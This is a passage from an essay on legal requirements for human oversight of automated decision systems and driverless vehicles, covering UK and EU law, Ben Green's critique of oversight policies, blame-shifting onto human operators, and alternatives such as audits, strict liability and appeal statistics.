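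Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the safeguards are too weak. In its September 2026 report, as Crick quotes it, the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. It said a reviewer should have enough information and independence to reach a view without the machine's influence. Crick, who advises a government department on science but was writing personally, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and time to act on that view.

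Requiring independent review is more expensive than it appears. Under a strict version of the committee's standard, reviewers would decide before seeing the machine's answer, so the organisation would pay for a full human decision each time. That might be right for a small number of serious decisions. For the rest, an appeal to someone who starts from the applicant's evidence would come closer to independence and cost less.

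The committee also wants an AI law and a single regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and both developers and the organisations that deploy their products would have to investigate risks (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply commits it to neither the law nor the regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the ICO had told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy weren't "insurmountable" under existing law.

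### Vehicles that may have no driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, a vehicle using an automated driving system that meets the relevant technical rules satisfies this requirement. Lawmakers in several countries have since written laws that don't require anyone to watch the road.

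Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in its wording. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, so a car that depends on a human monitor can't qualify as self-driving. The government must set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must take legal responsibility for how each vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

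A 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas but requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a low-risk condition by itself. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system its operator under traffic law, so the owner can be fined if an empty car illegally passes a school bus. Texas now also requires state authorisation.

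| Rule | What it covers | Must a person decide or confirm each case? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | No, except that two people must confirm remote biometric matches, with exemptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, unless contract, law or consent allows automation |
| UK data protection law since 2026 | The same kind of decisions | Usually not, but a person must be available on request |
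| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised self-driving vehicles | No, and nobody may need to be ready to take over at once |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves road vehicles to their own safety rules, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

The law is stricter about human oversight of a program that sorts job applications than of a driverless car because the reasons for oversight carry different weight in the two cases. A car that changes lanes isn't judging anybody, so no one needs an explanation or an appeal. Crashes are visible and countable, so a regulator can compare driverless cars with human drivers, and an insurer can pay the victims. Preventing crashes is the strongest reason to have people monitor the cars, but human monitors do this badly. A rejected applicant, by contrast, may never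 learn that the program made a mistake, and there is no simple count of the good candidates an employer missed.

### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, studied 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that oversight be meaningful. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms because the promise of a human check reassures people.

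The research on reviewers supports the first objection well, with exceptions such as the Allegheny screeners. The second is a claim about politics and is harder to test, but a court case shows how the reassurance can work. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after seeing his score from a commercial risk tool whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, ruling that courts could use such scores if the scores weren't the deciding factor and judges received written warnings about their limits. Loomis couldn't examine how his score was calculated, and the court accepted this partly because the judge had discretion.

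Green also worries that oversight rules shift the blame. If an algorithm harms somebody and an official could have overridden it, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can both blame the official. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, called this the moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

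The Uber crash in Tempe is a good test of the idea because the operator was at fault. An attentive driver would have had time to brake. In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for a criminal case against Uber. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber's own safety decisions had also contributed to the crash, but the only person convicted of a crime was the operator, who had the least power to change those decisions.

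Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements into five groups: failures of the human (such as fatigue or a lack of courage), faults in the machine, faults in the workflow, faults in the interface between person and machine, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Investigators who start by asking why the reviewer missed the error will tend to find a failure of the human.

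They also describe a trade-off between explanation and responsibility. If a person can only let a machine proceed or stop it, it is fairly clear who did what, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden. If the person and machine work through a decision together, each exchange reveals something about how they reached it, but it becomes hard to say whose decision it was. A law's requirements for a full explanation and for one clearly responsible person may therefore conflict.

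Companies can shift blame onto each other, as Green and Elish describe happening to employees. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to find faults. A small employer that buys a recruitment tool is in a somewhat similar position to the operator in the car, although the employer, unlike the operator, chose the tool.

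### What defenders of oversight reply

Gaube and colleagues accept most of the evidence. They write that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they propose designing it better. They define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to specific people and train them, and they measure its effectiveness by how much harm it prevents. They also divide it into three layers: someone corrects individual outputs, developers monitor the system's results over time and retrain it, and compliance officers enforce the rules.

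This answers Green only in part. If policies required what Gaube and colleagues describe, his first objection would be much weaker. But the policies he studied mostly didn't, and an agency under pressure to save money will choose the cheapest arrangement that satisfies the wording. The legal scholar Johann Laux takes that pressure seriously in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), which Crick describes as shifting attention from the reviewer to the institution, whose incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is real or ceremonial. Laux wants lawmakers to design oversight assuming that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, much as constitutions do with politicians.

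Article 14 provides another defence, because it aims at risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include managing risks and testing accuracy. Under the text, oversight supplements those measures and does not excuse a bad system. However, for most of the uses listed as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outsider checks whether the system relies mainly on human oversight to control its risks.

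I think a stronger, more practical reply is that a government could accept Green's critique, repeal its oversight rules, and never create better safeguards. Australia removed the officers who investigated welfare debts and put very little in their place. Even a poor reviewer sometimes resists a bad system, as Michigan's staff once did. This is a reason to have new safeguards working before repealing the old rules.

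### Proof before use, and institutional review

Green wants to shift from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision in question and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public could then review the proposal, which would need democratic approval before the agency could go ahead.

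It is hard to show that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take little effort but may not show whether reviewers catch errors, with experiments, which take a lot of resources and produce results that apply only to the setting tested.

Suppose an agency wants to test whether human review reduces errors, and its reviewers catch about half of the system's errors and wrongly override about 2% of its correct answers. To measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points, the agency needs about 96 cases with planted errors. To measure the false override rate to within one point, it needs about 750 correct cases. The break-even error rate, at which reviewers fix as many errors as they introduce, could then be anywhere from about 1.6% to 7%. The agency could conclude that review helps with a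 system that is wrong 10% of the time and does harm with one that is wrong 1% of the time, but it could not tell for error rates within that range.

The test would also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. About 11% of those cases contain an error, so if the real system is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers see errors eleven times as often as they would at work. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Keeping the error rate at 1% would take 9,600 cases, or 800 hours at five minutes each. A national tax office can spare that much staff time but a small town council can't, so it would make sense for the vendor or a regulator to run the test once for all the councils that use the same system in the same way.

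A majority may approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly, which is one reason to have courts and appeals as well as public approval.

### Audits, liability and appeals

An audit measures how often a system is wrong, including for people who never complain. It can replace a reviewer where mistakes are found before they do much harm, but it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. Someone with power over the system must also be responsible for the audit. In Michigan, checking ten cases would have exposed the fraud-detection software's errors, but someone would still have had to switch it off.

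Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. A 2018 British Act already does something similar for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't need to prove which line of code was wrong, and nobody has an incentive to put a person in the car to take the blame.

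Liability also lets the company find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and 100 of them each cost somebody €2,000. A company liable for these losses would owe €200,000, or €2 per decision. Human review at €5 per decision would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every error. A software improvement that halved the errors would save €1 per decision, so it would be worth buying at €0.50.

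Liability reduces errors only if victims claim. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay €0.20 per decision, so halving the errors saves it €0.10, and it won't buy an improvement that costs more than that. Most people whom a program has wrongly rejected don't know it, unlike people hit by a car. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, count software as a product and hold manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or discrimination. Liability is therefore most useful for cars and medical devices, and much less useful for decisions about benefits and jobs.

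Rights of appeal suit decisions about identifiable people who can say what the machine got wrong. They are also the cheapest way to meet the demand that ordinary administrative decisions be accountable and open to challenge. But appeals alone correct few errors. If 1,000 people receive a wrong decision, 20% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 160 decisions and leaves 840 uncorrected.

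A law could make those 160 successes help the others by requiring an agency to publish how often appellants win, and to stop applying a rule and reopen similar cases when that rate passes a set limit. In Australia, such a law would have stopped Robodebt after the first few dozen rulings against income averaging, without anyone having to review the several hundred thousand other debts before they went out.
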